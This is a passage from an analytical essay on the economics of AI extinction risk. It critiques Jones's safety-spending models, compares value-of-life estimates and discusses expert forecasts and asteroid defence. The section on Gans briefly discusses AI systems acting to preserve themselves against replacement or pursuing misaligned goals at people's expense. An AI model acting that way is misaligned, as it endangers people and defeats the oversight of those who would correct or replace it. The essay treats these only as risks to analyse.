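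With the other inputs fixed, the left side is proportional to the risk and equals 1 at a risk of about 0.33%. His exact formula puts this threshold at about 0.24%. Below that level the best budget is zero, but at a risk of 0.5% it is 8.3% of GDP. Starting from the baseline, making safety spending a fifth as effective also reduces the best budget to zero. In the simulations, the runs with no spending all combine a low risk with ineffective safety spending.

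### A problem with the size of the budget

The shares of GDP spent in the model are hard to reconcile with the value of life it uses. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. By Jones's figures, removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP, and this budget removes two-thirds of it. Each person gives up about $88,000 of consumption (1.58 × $56,000) to cut her risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. That is about $27 million per expected death prevented, in a model that values preventing a death at $10 million or less.

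The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of income, but spending as a share of ten years' income. All ten years of payments help reduce the risk, but the model charges the person for only one. If she is charged for all ten, the first dollar of safety spending buys about 42 cents' worth of survival at the baseline, or 60 cents at DOT's $14.2 million. The best budget at the baseline is then zero.

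With that correction, his ten-year results would apply to risks ten times as large. The 15.8% budget would fit a 10% risk of extinction, and the 8.3% budget would fit a 5% risk. Spending would be worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%, and the best budget would be zero in most of the simulations. These figures come from arithmetic on the inputs in Jones's March 2025 version. His August slides repeat his simulation results, and he still concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

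The correction leaves intact the basic calculation, in which avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, but it shows how much the result depends on how far the money lowers the risk. At Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect at least 0.1 points from the same sum. Neither assumption is based on a measured effect. Shulman and Thornley include nuclear war and pandemics, which explains some of the twentyfold gap, but the gap is far larger than any plausible disagreement over the VSL.

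Jones also assumes that the first billion dollars reduces risk only slightly more than the hundredth billion. Shulman and Thornley think returns fall steeply, which seems more realistic for a field that has received little money, because the easiest work is still undone. If they are right, there is a strong case for spending the first tens of billions but a weak one for spending several percent of GDP.

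In the August slides, Jones makes the more modest claim that spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. Break-even analysis can test this without his model. Ten years at that rate costs $1 trillion. At $14.2 million per death, the spending would have to prevent about 70,000 expected American deaths, which means lowering every American's risk by about 0.02 percentage points, or somewhat more after discounting. If the risk from AI is around 1%, that is a cut of about a fiftieth. A cut of that size is plausible, but no one knows enough to call the spending easy to justify.

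### How much extinction risk to accept

Jones had earlier asked the reverse question of how large a risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI could make everyone much richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the working-paper version of an article published in 2024, starts with a simple case in which society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see what drives the answer.

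People should keep the AI running as long as the extra growth is worth more than the added risk. Jones shows that they should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. A year of life in the United States is now worth about $250,000, or about six years of consumption. This ratio rises toward 10 as people grow richer, because they value survival more relative to extra goods.

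How fast the ratio rises depends on γ, a number that measures how sharply the satisfaction from an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. If γ is 1, a case known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. The ratio then reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and exposes them to a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit is 5, and because the ratio is already 6, nobody should switch the AI on whatever the value of γ.

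With γ at 2, satisfaction has a ceiling. On a scale where death counts as 0 and life at today's American living standard counts as 6, unlimited wealth counts as 7. Jones therefore finds that even a "singularity," in which AI makes consumption infinite, justifies only a small risk of death. It would add at most 1 point, and ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually add much of that without AI.

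His second model has a single gamble at the start and allows AI to halve ordinary death rates, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

| How fast satisfaction levels off | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
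| γ = 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives matter so much because, like survival, they give people more years of life. At the discount rate Jones uses, the future is worth 50 years of life if the death rate is 1% a year, and about 67 if it is 0.5%. A person who cares only about years of life would accept up to a 25% risk of losing everything to get the longer future, since three-quarters of 67 is about 50. Someone who expects to die of cancer or heart disease may not care much whether AI or illness is the greater threat.

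The published article's numbers differ slightly. In the slides, Jones summarizes the article as accepting a risk of 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, and about 25% if AI would halve death rates. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), he explains that entrepreneurs who tolerate more risk than the average person may take gambles that others would refuse. He also expects poorer countries to accept more risk, because extra income is worth more to them.

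The choice of γ can be compared with evidence on how the VSL rises with income. When a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a 1% rise in income raises the dollar value of that year by about 1.2% under log utility (γ = 1), 2.2% if γ is 2, and 3.2% if γ is 3. DOT uses 1.0%, the later American studies it reviewed found 1.3% to 1.6%, and the repeated survey in China implied about 3%. The American estimates are closer to the row of the table where a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable. Using the middle of their range, 1.45%, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of about 16% for AI that raises growth to 10%, though he does not report this result himself. The calculation also stretches the evidence, since the studies compare people whose incomes differ by far less than a factor of 55.

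Jones's simple model assumes no growth without AI. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma*, which summarizes and extends Jones's paper, tests how much the results depend on that assumption by adding ordinary growth of 2% a year. In one case, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another it falls to zero. Houlden also warns against taking any of the numbers literally. Jones leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, but acknowledges that many would consider extinction worse.

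The two papers by Jones show that putting a value on life doesn't by itself favor caution. In the earlier paper's model, a person with a γ of 2 would accept the later paper's 1% risk if AI brought 10% growth. The later paper assumes that companies will develop AI regardless and considers only how much to spend on making it safer. Someone could consistently accept the risk and still want to spend a great deal to reduce it.

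### A minister's endorsement

On May 21, 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and serving minister in the Australian government, gave a lecture on the economics of human extinction, which the Australian Treasury published as *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). Leigh endorses the reasoning behind the VSL and considers it often sufficient for policy analysis. Citing Jones, he argues that large spending is justified even if future generations are given no weight, and he concludes that nobody needs "heroic ethical assumptions" to take extinction seriously.

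Jones's baseline result is 15.8% of GDP. Leigh reports it as "above 8 per cent of GDP," which is the mean of the simulations, and Jones's own conclusion also conflates the two figures. Neither deserves much weight until the problem with the units is resolved. Leigh also repeats the comparison with Covid-19 with fewer reservations than Jones had.

Leigh's explanation of why governments spend so little on prevention is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on the size of the budget. A company that builds a more capable AI system keeps much of the profit, while the benefit of making it safer goes mostly to other people. A country that pays for safety research protects every other country for free. A politician who prevents a disaster has nothing to show voters. Leigh wants governments to assess how each new technology affects the chance of extinction, as well as how it affects output. He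 suggests that a country of Australia's size specialize in one area of safety, such as cybersecurity or testing AI systems.

Leigh counts future generations in his own argument, and he finds it hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no moral value. He accepts that expected values are harder to use for extinction, because its probability can't be worked out from records the way an insurer works out the chance of a house fire. He would still keep cost-benefit analysis, because without it governments would lose a disciplined way to think about the size of the loss. He says he is not advocating a single policy, and he doesn't propose a budget.

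## Whether a price for small risks fits the death of everyone

The budgets in the previous section use a price that economists estimated from small risks, mostly those of dangerous jobs. The risk of an AI catastrophe could be far larger, and it could kill everyone at once. A country that paid to prevent it would also protect every other country. Economists disagree about how much each of these differences matters.

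### How far the price can stretch

If willingness to pay rose in proportion to risk, a VSL of $14.2 million would mean that a person would pay $142,000 to remove a 1% risk of death and $1.42 million to remove a 10% risk. The second sum is about 25 years of the average American's consumption. Proportionality fails for large risks because each dollar a person gives up matters more to her than the one before. She can pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk without much trouble, but to pay $1.42 million she would have to cut spending on food and rent.

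The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck supply a formula that allows for this. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, ask how far everyone's consumption would have to fall to be as bad as a disaster that kills a fraction p of the population. The same equation gives the share of her lifetime consumption that one person would pay to remove a probability p of her own death:

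share = 1 − [1 + (γ − 1) × s × p]^(−1/(γ − 1))

Here s is the VSL divided by lifetime consumption. They set it at 7, because most estimates lie between 3 and 10. As in Jones's work, γ measures how fast satisfaction levels off as people get richer. If γ is 2, the formula shortens to s·p / (1 + s·p). A VSL of $14.2 million and an s of 7 imply a lifetime consumption of about $2 million, which gives these payments:

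| Risk removed | Straight line | Martin and Pindyck's formula, γ = 2 | Share of lifetime consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $142 | $142 | 0.007% |
| 1% | $142,000 | $133,000 | 6.5% |
| 5% | $710,000 | $526,000 | 26% |
| 10% | $1.42 million | $835,000 | 41% |
| 50% | $7.1 million | $1.58 million | 78% |
| 100% | $14.2 million | $1.78 million | 88% |

Scaling the price in proportion to the risk is nearly right for a 1% risk of death but gives a figure 70% too high for a 10% risk. Even the lower figures err on the high side, because they assume that a person can spend a lifetime's earnings in advance.

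The bottom row shows that the VSL is not the price a person would pay to avoid certain death. Martin and Pindyck cite a study by Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour that estimated both quantities from the health spending of about 8,000 people. The VSL was $8.4 million, but the most a person would pay "at gunpoint" was $447,000. The two figures are compatible because the VSL is a rate for tiny risks, while the gunpoint figure is limited by what people own.

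The same confusion makes the national total look absurd. Martin and Pindyck calculate that adding up ordinary VSLs for the whole American population gives about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of the next 40 years of GDP. They accept that this kind of sum overstates what a society would pay when many lives are at stake. But even after cutting s from 7 to 2 or 3, they still estimate a willingness to pay of 4 to 9% of consumption every year to eliminate major pandemics.

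Most proposals, though, reduce risk only slightly. Shulman and Thornley's package lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points, and at that size the curve reduces the benefit by only 0.4%. The objection about size is therefore strong against claims about removing a 10% risk altogether but weak against a $10 billion research program.

Jones's budgets are large enough for the curve to matter, and his model already includes it. His quick approximation assumes that every dollar of safety spending reduces people's satisfaction by the same amount, and that the benefit of each further dollar falls only slowly. It puts the best budget at 40% of GDP, whereas the full model gives 15.8%. In the full model, each further dollar reduces satisfaction by more than the one before, so that at 15.8% the last dollar reduces it about 41% more than the first. The benefit of each further dollar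 also falls faster. Either change alone would bring the 40% down to 21 or 22%. The curve doesn't fix the separate problem with Jones's units.

*The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) shows that the amount people would pay to remove a risk rises less than in proportion to its size, while the compensation they would want for accepting it rises more than in proportion. In 1997 British researchers asked 167 people about an injury that meant two weeks in hospital and a full recovery after 18 months. On average, people would pay £5,258 to avoid it for certain but wanted £33,746 to put up with it. If this curvature alone explained the gap, people would have to behave as though they owned only about £6,000, so some of the gap must come from a dislike of being made worse off.

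Most people didn't choose the risk from AI, so the right sum may be what they would accept as compensation for bearing it, as with the newly imposed risks that Viscusi studied. In that case, even extrapolating in a straight line from the price of small risks gives too low a figure.

### Whether a disaster is worse than the same deaths one by one

Adding up VSLs treats 30 deaths in one accident as being as bad as 30 separate deaths. British Rail departed from this in 1994, when it adopted a VSL of about £2 million for accidents that threatened many people or gave them little control. That was 2.8 times the road value, which it kept for accidents such as a single death on a platform. The higher figure was based on the judgment of experienced officials, who had weighed factors such as dread, blame and the potential for catastrophe.

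After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground paid for research into how it should value safety. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, concluded that Underground safety deserved a substantial premium over road safety, but that the premium owed "nothing whatsoever" to the possibility of large accidents. People cared about control, responsibility and whether they had chosen the risk.

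In the main study, researchers questioned 30 groups of six to eight people who used both cars and the Underground. Two-thirds disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and a fifth agreed. The researchers then offered two schemes of equal cost, one to prevent small accidents and one to prevent large ones, each of which would prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. Forty-six percent preferred the scheme for small accidents, 23% preferred the one for large accidents, and the rest thought them equally good. When asked how many deaths would make the schemes equal, people gave answers that valued a death in a large accident at 0.98 times a death in a small one.

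Jones-Lee and his colleagues later decided that they had averaged the answers badly. If half a group thinks A is twice as important as B and the other half thinks the reverse, the average ratio is 1.25 whether it is calculated as A to B or B to A. They replaced the simple average with an index that gives each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction of 1. This changed the 0.98 to 0.79.

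*Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* reports the view of Philip Thomas, an engineering professor at City University London, that the index favors low values. His criticism has merit, because someone who thinks a disaster death is 100 times worse raises the index only slightly more than someone who thinks it is ten times worse. But the simple average showed no premium for disasters either.

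Later research found at most a small premium for deaths in large accidents. In 1998 only 20% of those questioned thought large accidents were a good reason to favor rail safety over road safety. After the Ladbroke Grove crash, 23% of a second sample agreed. In 2003 the rail industry dropped its separate value for disasters. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) reports two 2006 surveys with almost 3,000 participants. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, the pooled answers gave a death in a large collision 1.18 times the value of a single passenger's death, and a death in a tunnel fire 1.11 times.

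The surveys are good evidence about train crashes but only weak evidence about human extinction, because the accidents they described killed about 30 people and left everyone else alive. Some of the Underground passengers also doubted that spending could prevent large accidents, since each has its own peculiar cause. Their answers partly reflected that doubt, and people may also doubt that spending could prevent an AI catastrophe.

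Adding up the values of individual deaths probably gives a minimum price for the death of everyone, not a fair one. The VSL formula subtracts the satisfaction a person takes in what her heirs will receive. If her heirs would die too, there is nothing to subtract, so she should pay more to avoid the risk, even if she cares only about her own prospects and her family's. Anyone who values future generations will pay more still. Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be bad at all, but to bring the price down they would have to persuade people not to mind about their children.

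### Several catastrophes at once

Adding is also unreliable when a government faces more than one catastrophe. AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war might each justify a large budget when considered separately, but the combined budget might be too large.

In *Death and Destruction*, Martin and Pindyck (2017) summarize their earlier work with an example in which society faces five catastrophes, each worth the cost of averting when considered on its own. The best policy may still be to avert only three, because each project permanently takes a share of consumption and leaves people with less to spend on the next.

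Invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose averting any one of the five is worth 20% of consumption forever and costs a permanent tax of 13%. If γ is 2, averting two is worth 33% rather than 40%, and averting all five is worth 56% rather than 100%. Under Martin and Pindyck's rule for catastrophes that destroy consumption, averting n of them leaves people as well off as if they had this multiple of their present consumption:

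(1 + 0.25n) × 0.87^n

Averting one catastrophe is as good as a 9% rise in consumption. Averting three is as good as a 15.2% rise, averting four a 14.6% rise, and averting all five a 12.1% rise. A project to avert the fourth passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but it makes everyone worse off if projects to avert the first three are already under way.

The original model counted only lost consumption. In 2020, Martin and Pindyck added deaths by converting each one into an equivalent loss of consumption. With s at 7 and γ at 2, dying is as bad as living on an eighth of one's normal consumption. A pandemic that killed 5% of people would then be as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

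They applied this to pandemics that strike about once in 50 years and kill around 4% of the population on average. Avoiding them would be worth roughly 10% of consumption, and avoiding deep recessions roughly 23%. Avoiding both would be worth less than the sum of the two, but the threats also make each other worse. An analysis of pandemics alone would miss about 40% of the value of avoiding them, which comes from the danger that a recession will make people poor before or after a pandemic.

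Both effects apply to AI, but in opposite directions. The overlap in costs hardly matters for programs of a few billion dollars a year, but it matters a lot for Jones's 15.8% of GDP. The other threats, which his model leaves out, would make survival somewhat more valuable or the future somewhat less certain, depending on what they are.

A catastrophe that some people survive also does damage that the VSL doesn't measure. Suppose an AI disaster kills half the population and halves the consumption of the rest. On Martin and Pindyck's scale, counting only the deaths misses an eighth of the loss. If the survivors lose three-quarters of their consumption, it misses 30%. Martin and Pindyck assume that a pandemic leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged, though they admit that Covid-19 did not.

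### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in a 2009 article on climate change that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem. If it holds, cost-benefit analysis can't determine how much to spend, because every finite sum is too small.

One of the theorem's two assumptions is that losses grow without limit as people approach destitution. Economists often use a measure of satisfaction that, with γ at 2, scores normal consumption at −1, a quarter of normal at −4, a hundredth at −100 and zero at minus infinity. An extra dollar is worth 100 times as much at a tenth of normal consumption as at normal consumption, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth.

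The other assumption is about how quickly outcomes become less likely as they get worse. People who have seen little of a danger must guess how widely its effects might vary, and their uncertainty about that guess adds probability to the extremes. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the probability of extreme outcomes becomes negligible much faster.

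A simplified example shows how the two assumptions combine. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of normal, a 1-in-1,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 1-in-10,000 chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. To find what one guaranteed extra dollar in that future is worth today, multiply each probability by the value of a dollar in that outcome:

(1/100 × 100) + (1/1,000 × 10,000) + (1/10,000 × 1,000,000) + … = 1 + 10 + 100 + …

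Each step is ten times less likely than the one before, but a dollar is worth a hundred times more, so the total grows without limit. If each step were a thousand times less likely, the terms would shrink and the total would be finite. Weitzman proved a general version of the first case, in which people should give up any amount today to have a little more for certain later.

A limit on how bad things can get removes the infinity, and the VSL can supply that limit. If nothing is worse than death, and death is as bad as living on an eighth of normal consumption, an extra dollar is never worth more than 64 times (8 × 8) what it is worth now. The total in the example becomes 0.71. The range of published VSLs, with s from 3 to 10, gives totals between about 0.2 and 1.1. Jones's model has a similar limit, since death has a value of zero and the VSL determines how far above zero ordinary life is.

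Weitzman knew that such a limit would make the answer finite, but he thought it solved little because the answer would then depend on where the limit was set. If the example's limit were a thousandth of normal consumption instead of an eighth, the total would be 122. He also thought that for the worst outcomes the limit should reflect the value of civilization or of the human species, which no wage study has measured. This is a fair worry, but a limit of a thousandth corresponds to a VSL of around $2 billion, so anyone who wants a limit that low would have to explain why the end of humanity is more than a hundred times worse than the deaths of all the people in it.

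William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat and people are extremely averse to risk. He objected to the idea that ruin is infinitely bad, because people would then give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of it, and nobody does. He also argued that societies can learn and change course before the worst happens. That argument is stronger for a climate that warms over decades than for an AI system that might do its damage before anybody understood it.

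Pindyck replied in 2011 that the debate over fat tails was partly irrelevant, because once the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more, depending on the probabilities and the size of the losses. He also noted that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes. If the theorem justified unlimited spending on each, it would not help divide the money among them. People can't pay an unlimited sum in any case. In his model with Martin, willingness to pay rises only to 100% of consumption when the loss becomes unbounded.

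Taken literally, the dismal theorem is therefore no reason to abandon the VSL. More modestly, it shows that for extreme risks, an assumption about the worst case can matter more than all the evidence about ordinary ones. Published values reflect little agreement about that assumption. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, notes that estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, partly because definitions of the catastrophe differ. At DOT's value, $10 billion is the value of preventing about 700 deaths. Barrett avoids the VSL and compares measures by how much risk each removes per dollar, which is enough to rank them but not to show when to stop spending on them.

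### What asteroid spending shows

A government that spends money on car safety mostly protects its own citizens. Covid-19 measures worked similarly, because people who stayed home lowered their own risk and governments could vaccinate their own populations first. But no country can keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on Jones's paper, uses asteroids to see what governments actually pay when other countries share the benefits.

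In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects 140 meters across or larger by 2020, but for years it provided little money. Serious work on deflection began around 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid big enough to destroy a city. Chevalier puts American spending at under $2 billion from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025, and rounds the total up to $3 billion. She then works out the value of life that this implies:

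- An asteroid causes mass casualties in one area with a probability of about 1 in 20,000 a year. The United States covers 2% of the Earth's surface, so its share is 1 in a million.
- An asteroid that could cause civilization to collapse arrives with a probability of about 1 in 700,000 a year.
- Together these make 2.4 in a million a year. Chevalier guesses that the spending halved the risk, which over ten years is a cut of 12 in a million.
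- Across 340 million Americans, that prevents about 4,100 expected deaths, at a cost of about $0.75 million each.

Jones's model uses $7.5 million for the same purpose, or ten times as much. Chevalier concludes that the United States spends far less on this extinction risk than the VSL would justify.

Her first step overstates the program's benefit because it counts an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed all 340 million Americans. If such an impact would kill a million people, halving that risk for ten years would prevent only about five expected American deaths, so nearly all the benefit must come from larger asteroids. The table repeats the calculation for those alone, with the same $3 billion and the same halving of the risk.

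| What the program prevents | Expected American deaths prevented | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's calculation | 4,100 | $0.75 million |
| Civilization-level asteroid that kills every American | 2,430 | $1.2 million |
| The same asteroid, if it kills half of them | 1,210 | $2.5 million |
| The same asteroid, if it kills one in ten | 243 | $12 million |
| Only an asteroid that causes extinction | 17 | $176 million |

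The last row uses a probability of about 1 in 100 million a year, which *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) takes from earlier research. The implied value matches Jones's $7.5 million if a civilization-level asteroid would kill about one American in six. Assuming that the program halves the risk from such asteroids is also bold, since both the 2005 law and the DART test dealt mainly with smaller ones. If the program removed only a tenth of that risk, the second row would rise to $6.2 million. The implied values could fall if the benefits last well beyond ten years. Asteroid spending may be too low, but Chevalier's figure doesn't show that it is.

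A low price for a safety program is also poor evidence that the government puts a low value on lives. Martin and Pindyck stress that willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give, and that the actual cost may be much less. By adopting a program that cost $1.2 million per expected life saved, the government showed that it valued a life at that much or more, just as Carlson could infer only a minimum from the ejection capsule. The figure would equal the government's valuation only if further spending would have kept buying safety at the same rate. Chevalier assumes this but says the assumption may be wrong. Congress's failure for years to fund its own asteroid survey is better evidence of neglect.

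Reliance on other countries explains less of any American shortfall than it seems to, because Chevalier counts only American lives. Even if the United States ignored the benefit to foreigners, it should have spent up to the value of its own citizens' lives, unless it expected another country to do the work. No other country was doing much. The largest other effort is Hera, a European mission costing about $398 million to inspect the asteroid that DART hit. Europe does not appear to be relying on NASA either. Chevalier estimates that it spends about half as much per person as the United States, and its income and VSL are also about half the American level.

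Leaving the cost to others is a better explanation for everybody else. If a country of 10 million people paid the $3 billion alone, it would prevent about 71 expected deaths among its citizens, even if a civilization-level asteroid would kill them all. That is $42 million per death prevented, more than any government pays. The country could value its people's lives as highly as the United States does and still be right not to build its own DART. If everyone on Earth counts, American and European spending together comes to roughly $60,000 per expected life saved on the same assumptions, about a sixtieth of the global average VSL. Low spending worldwide is therefore very weak evidence of how much people want to survive.

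Opinion polls point the same way. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of American adults called asteroid defense a top priority for NASA, and 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. Answering cost people nothing, so the survey can't put a dollar value on their concern, but their answers are hard to reconcile with indifference. Chevalier suggests that voters may care a great deal about extinction and still be unable to judge whether a government is spending enough to prevent an unlikely one. She expects this to be harder to judge for AI, because astronomers can at least calculate the odds of an impact. When she wrote, Congress and the president had kept asteroid spending in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

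Asteroids are also the easier problem politically, because nobody profits from making an impact more likely. AI brings large and immediate profits, so if safety means holding back a country's own companies, it costs more than a research budget. Other countries could then enjoy the lower risk without sharing the cost, or speed up their own development and push the risk back up. Chevalier thinks the temptation is strongest where people would gain most from quick growth, which fits Jones's expectation that poorer countries will accept more risk. If one country's restraint leads another to go faster, it might even raise the overall risk, so a single government's cost-benefit analysis could be wrong even with an accurate VSL.

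## What to do when the probability is unknown

Economists' disputes leave a roughly tenfold range for the American VSL, from $2.8 million after the largest correction for publication bias to $28.4 million when an agency doubles it for children. Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone differ by a factor of more than 100. Better wage data can settle some of the disputes about the VSL, but only a catastrophe, or a very long wait without one, could settle those about the probability of extinction. A government that wants to act before then has to do so without a reliable estimate of that probability.

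### Forecasts in place of counts

When NHTSA assessed rear cameras, it knew that reversing vehicles killed about 267 people a year. The FAA had six accidents from which to judge the danger of tired pilots. No AI catastrophe has happened, so regulators have no comparable record. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* notes that global catastrophes in general lack such a record, and that most studies of them therefore rely on heavy assumptions, simulations or expert opinion.

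The most careful collection of opinions is a few years old. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which more than 200 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, who had proved unusually accurate at predicting political and economic events, and others were specialists in the threats themselves. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a blog post, lists their main results:

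| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Here a catastrophe means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive. The two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of 8 for 2100, 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030.

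AI researchers gave higher figures in a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power over humanity's future. When asked instead about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, respondents gave a median of 10%. That is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so its probability can't be higher. The survey also combines extinction with loss of power, and the VSL can't price loss of power.

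In Jones's model, the best safety budget is zero when the risk of extinction is below about 0.24%, or about 2.4% once his units are corrected. The superforecasters' estimates are above the lower threshold for 2100 but below it for 2050, while the domain experts' estimates are above it for both years. Only the experts' estimate for 2100 and the AI researchers' 5% are above the higher threshold. Jones also assumes that the danger arrives in ten years. The closest date in the tournament is 2030, eight years after the forecasts, and even the experts' estimate for that year is far below both thresholds. So whether the best budget in the model is above zero depends on which group's estimate and which date a government uses.

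Past accuracy doesn't show which group to trust. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems did it in July 2025. But when the institute checked the tournament's early questions, it found no clear link between people's accuracy and their views about extinction. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is some reason to think the 2022 figures for the near future are too low, but is little help in judging whether a more capable AI would kill anyone.

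More discussion hasn't narrowed the disagreement much either. In a follow-up project, the institute had people who were worried about AI debate skeptics for weeks. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the skeptics.

### Gans's doubt about the motive

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the reason for expecting extinction, not Jones's arithmetic. At the conference where Jones presented his paper, Gans met many people who feared that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would kill everyone because it saw people as a threat to its existence. He replies that AI is so valuable to people that they aren't slowing it down. If so, they have no reason to threaten it, and it has no reason to kill them. In his view, the danger would arise only if AI stopped being economically valuable.

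The argument covers only part of the worry. A company can value AI highly and still switch off a particular system when a better one is ready, so a system that cared about its own survival would have something to fear even in a boom. Self-defense is also only one possible motive. An AI pursuing a badly chosen goal might harm people who posed no threat to it, because they were in the way or because it wanted the resources they depend on.

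Gans still thinks AI carries significant risks, but he expects them earlier, once AI is strong enough for malicious people to do great harm with it. If he is right, the figures for catastrophe, which were higher in the tournament, matter more than those for extinction. He also says that the only known way to deal with a superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, which he doesn't expect anyone to do. If true, this would undercut Jones's assumption that spending on safety steadily reduces risk.

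### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis avoids estimating how much a measure will reduce the risk. It asks how much the measure would have to reduce the risk to cover its cost:

required cut in yearly risk = yearly cost ÷ (VSL × population)

A measure that costs $10 billion a year and protects 340 million Americans breaks even if it cuts each person's annual risk of death by an average of $10 billion ÷ ($14.2 million × 340 million), or about 2 in a million. That is about 700 expected deaths prevented a year.

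Almost any proposal passes a threshold this low, because the same tiny reduction in risk is counted for each of 340 million people. Nobody can tell whether a safety institute or a licensing law would lower the yearly risk by 2 in a million, leave it unchanged, or raise it by 2 in a million because less careful foreign companies moved ahead. Supporters of a law and supporters of its repeal can each claim the necessary reduction of 2 in a million, and no evidence will contradict either.

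Forecasts provide a rough check. If the risk of extinction by 2100 were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, it would be about 49 in a million a year using the superforecasters' estimate and 385 in a million using the domain experts'. The table shows how much of that risk a measure would have to remove.

| Yearly cost | Required cut in yearly risk | Share of superforecasters' risk | Share of domain experts' risk |
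|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2 in a million | 4% | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | 21 in a million | 43% | 5% |
| $300 billion | 62 in a million | More than all of it | 16% |
| $1 trillion | 207 in a million | More than all of it | 54% |

Break-even analysis is therefore useful for judging expensive proposals. American lives saved from extinction can't alone justify spending 1% of GDP, about $300 billion a year, if the superforecasters' figure is right, but they could if the experts' figure is right and the money removed a sixth of the risk. The test rules out very little when the spending is $10 billion.

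Spreading the risk evenly over time makes near-term spending look more worthwhile than it is, because both groups put most of the risk after 2050. The superforecasters estimate a total risk of about 1 in 8 million a year between 2022 and 2030, so $10 billion spent in those years would have to lower later risk by enough to justify the cost after discounting.

The blog post that lists the forecasts works in the opposite direction. It starts from the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and, with a VSL of $7 million and a discount rate of 3%, values reducing that risk by one-hundredth at up to $8.4 billion for the United States, or about $300 million a year. It cites an estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Even the low forecasts would justify spending more than that if the money could reduce the risk by one-hundredth.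 The writer thinks it probably could but gives no evidence of what any program has achieved.

### What American guidance allows

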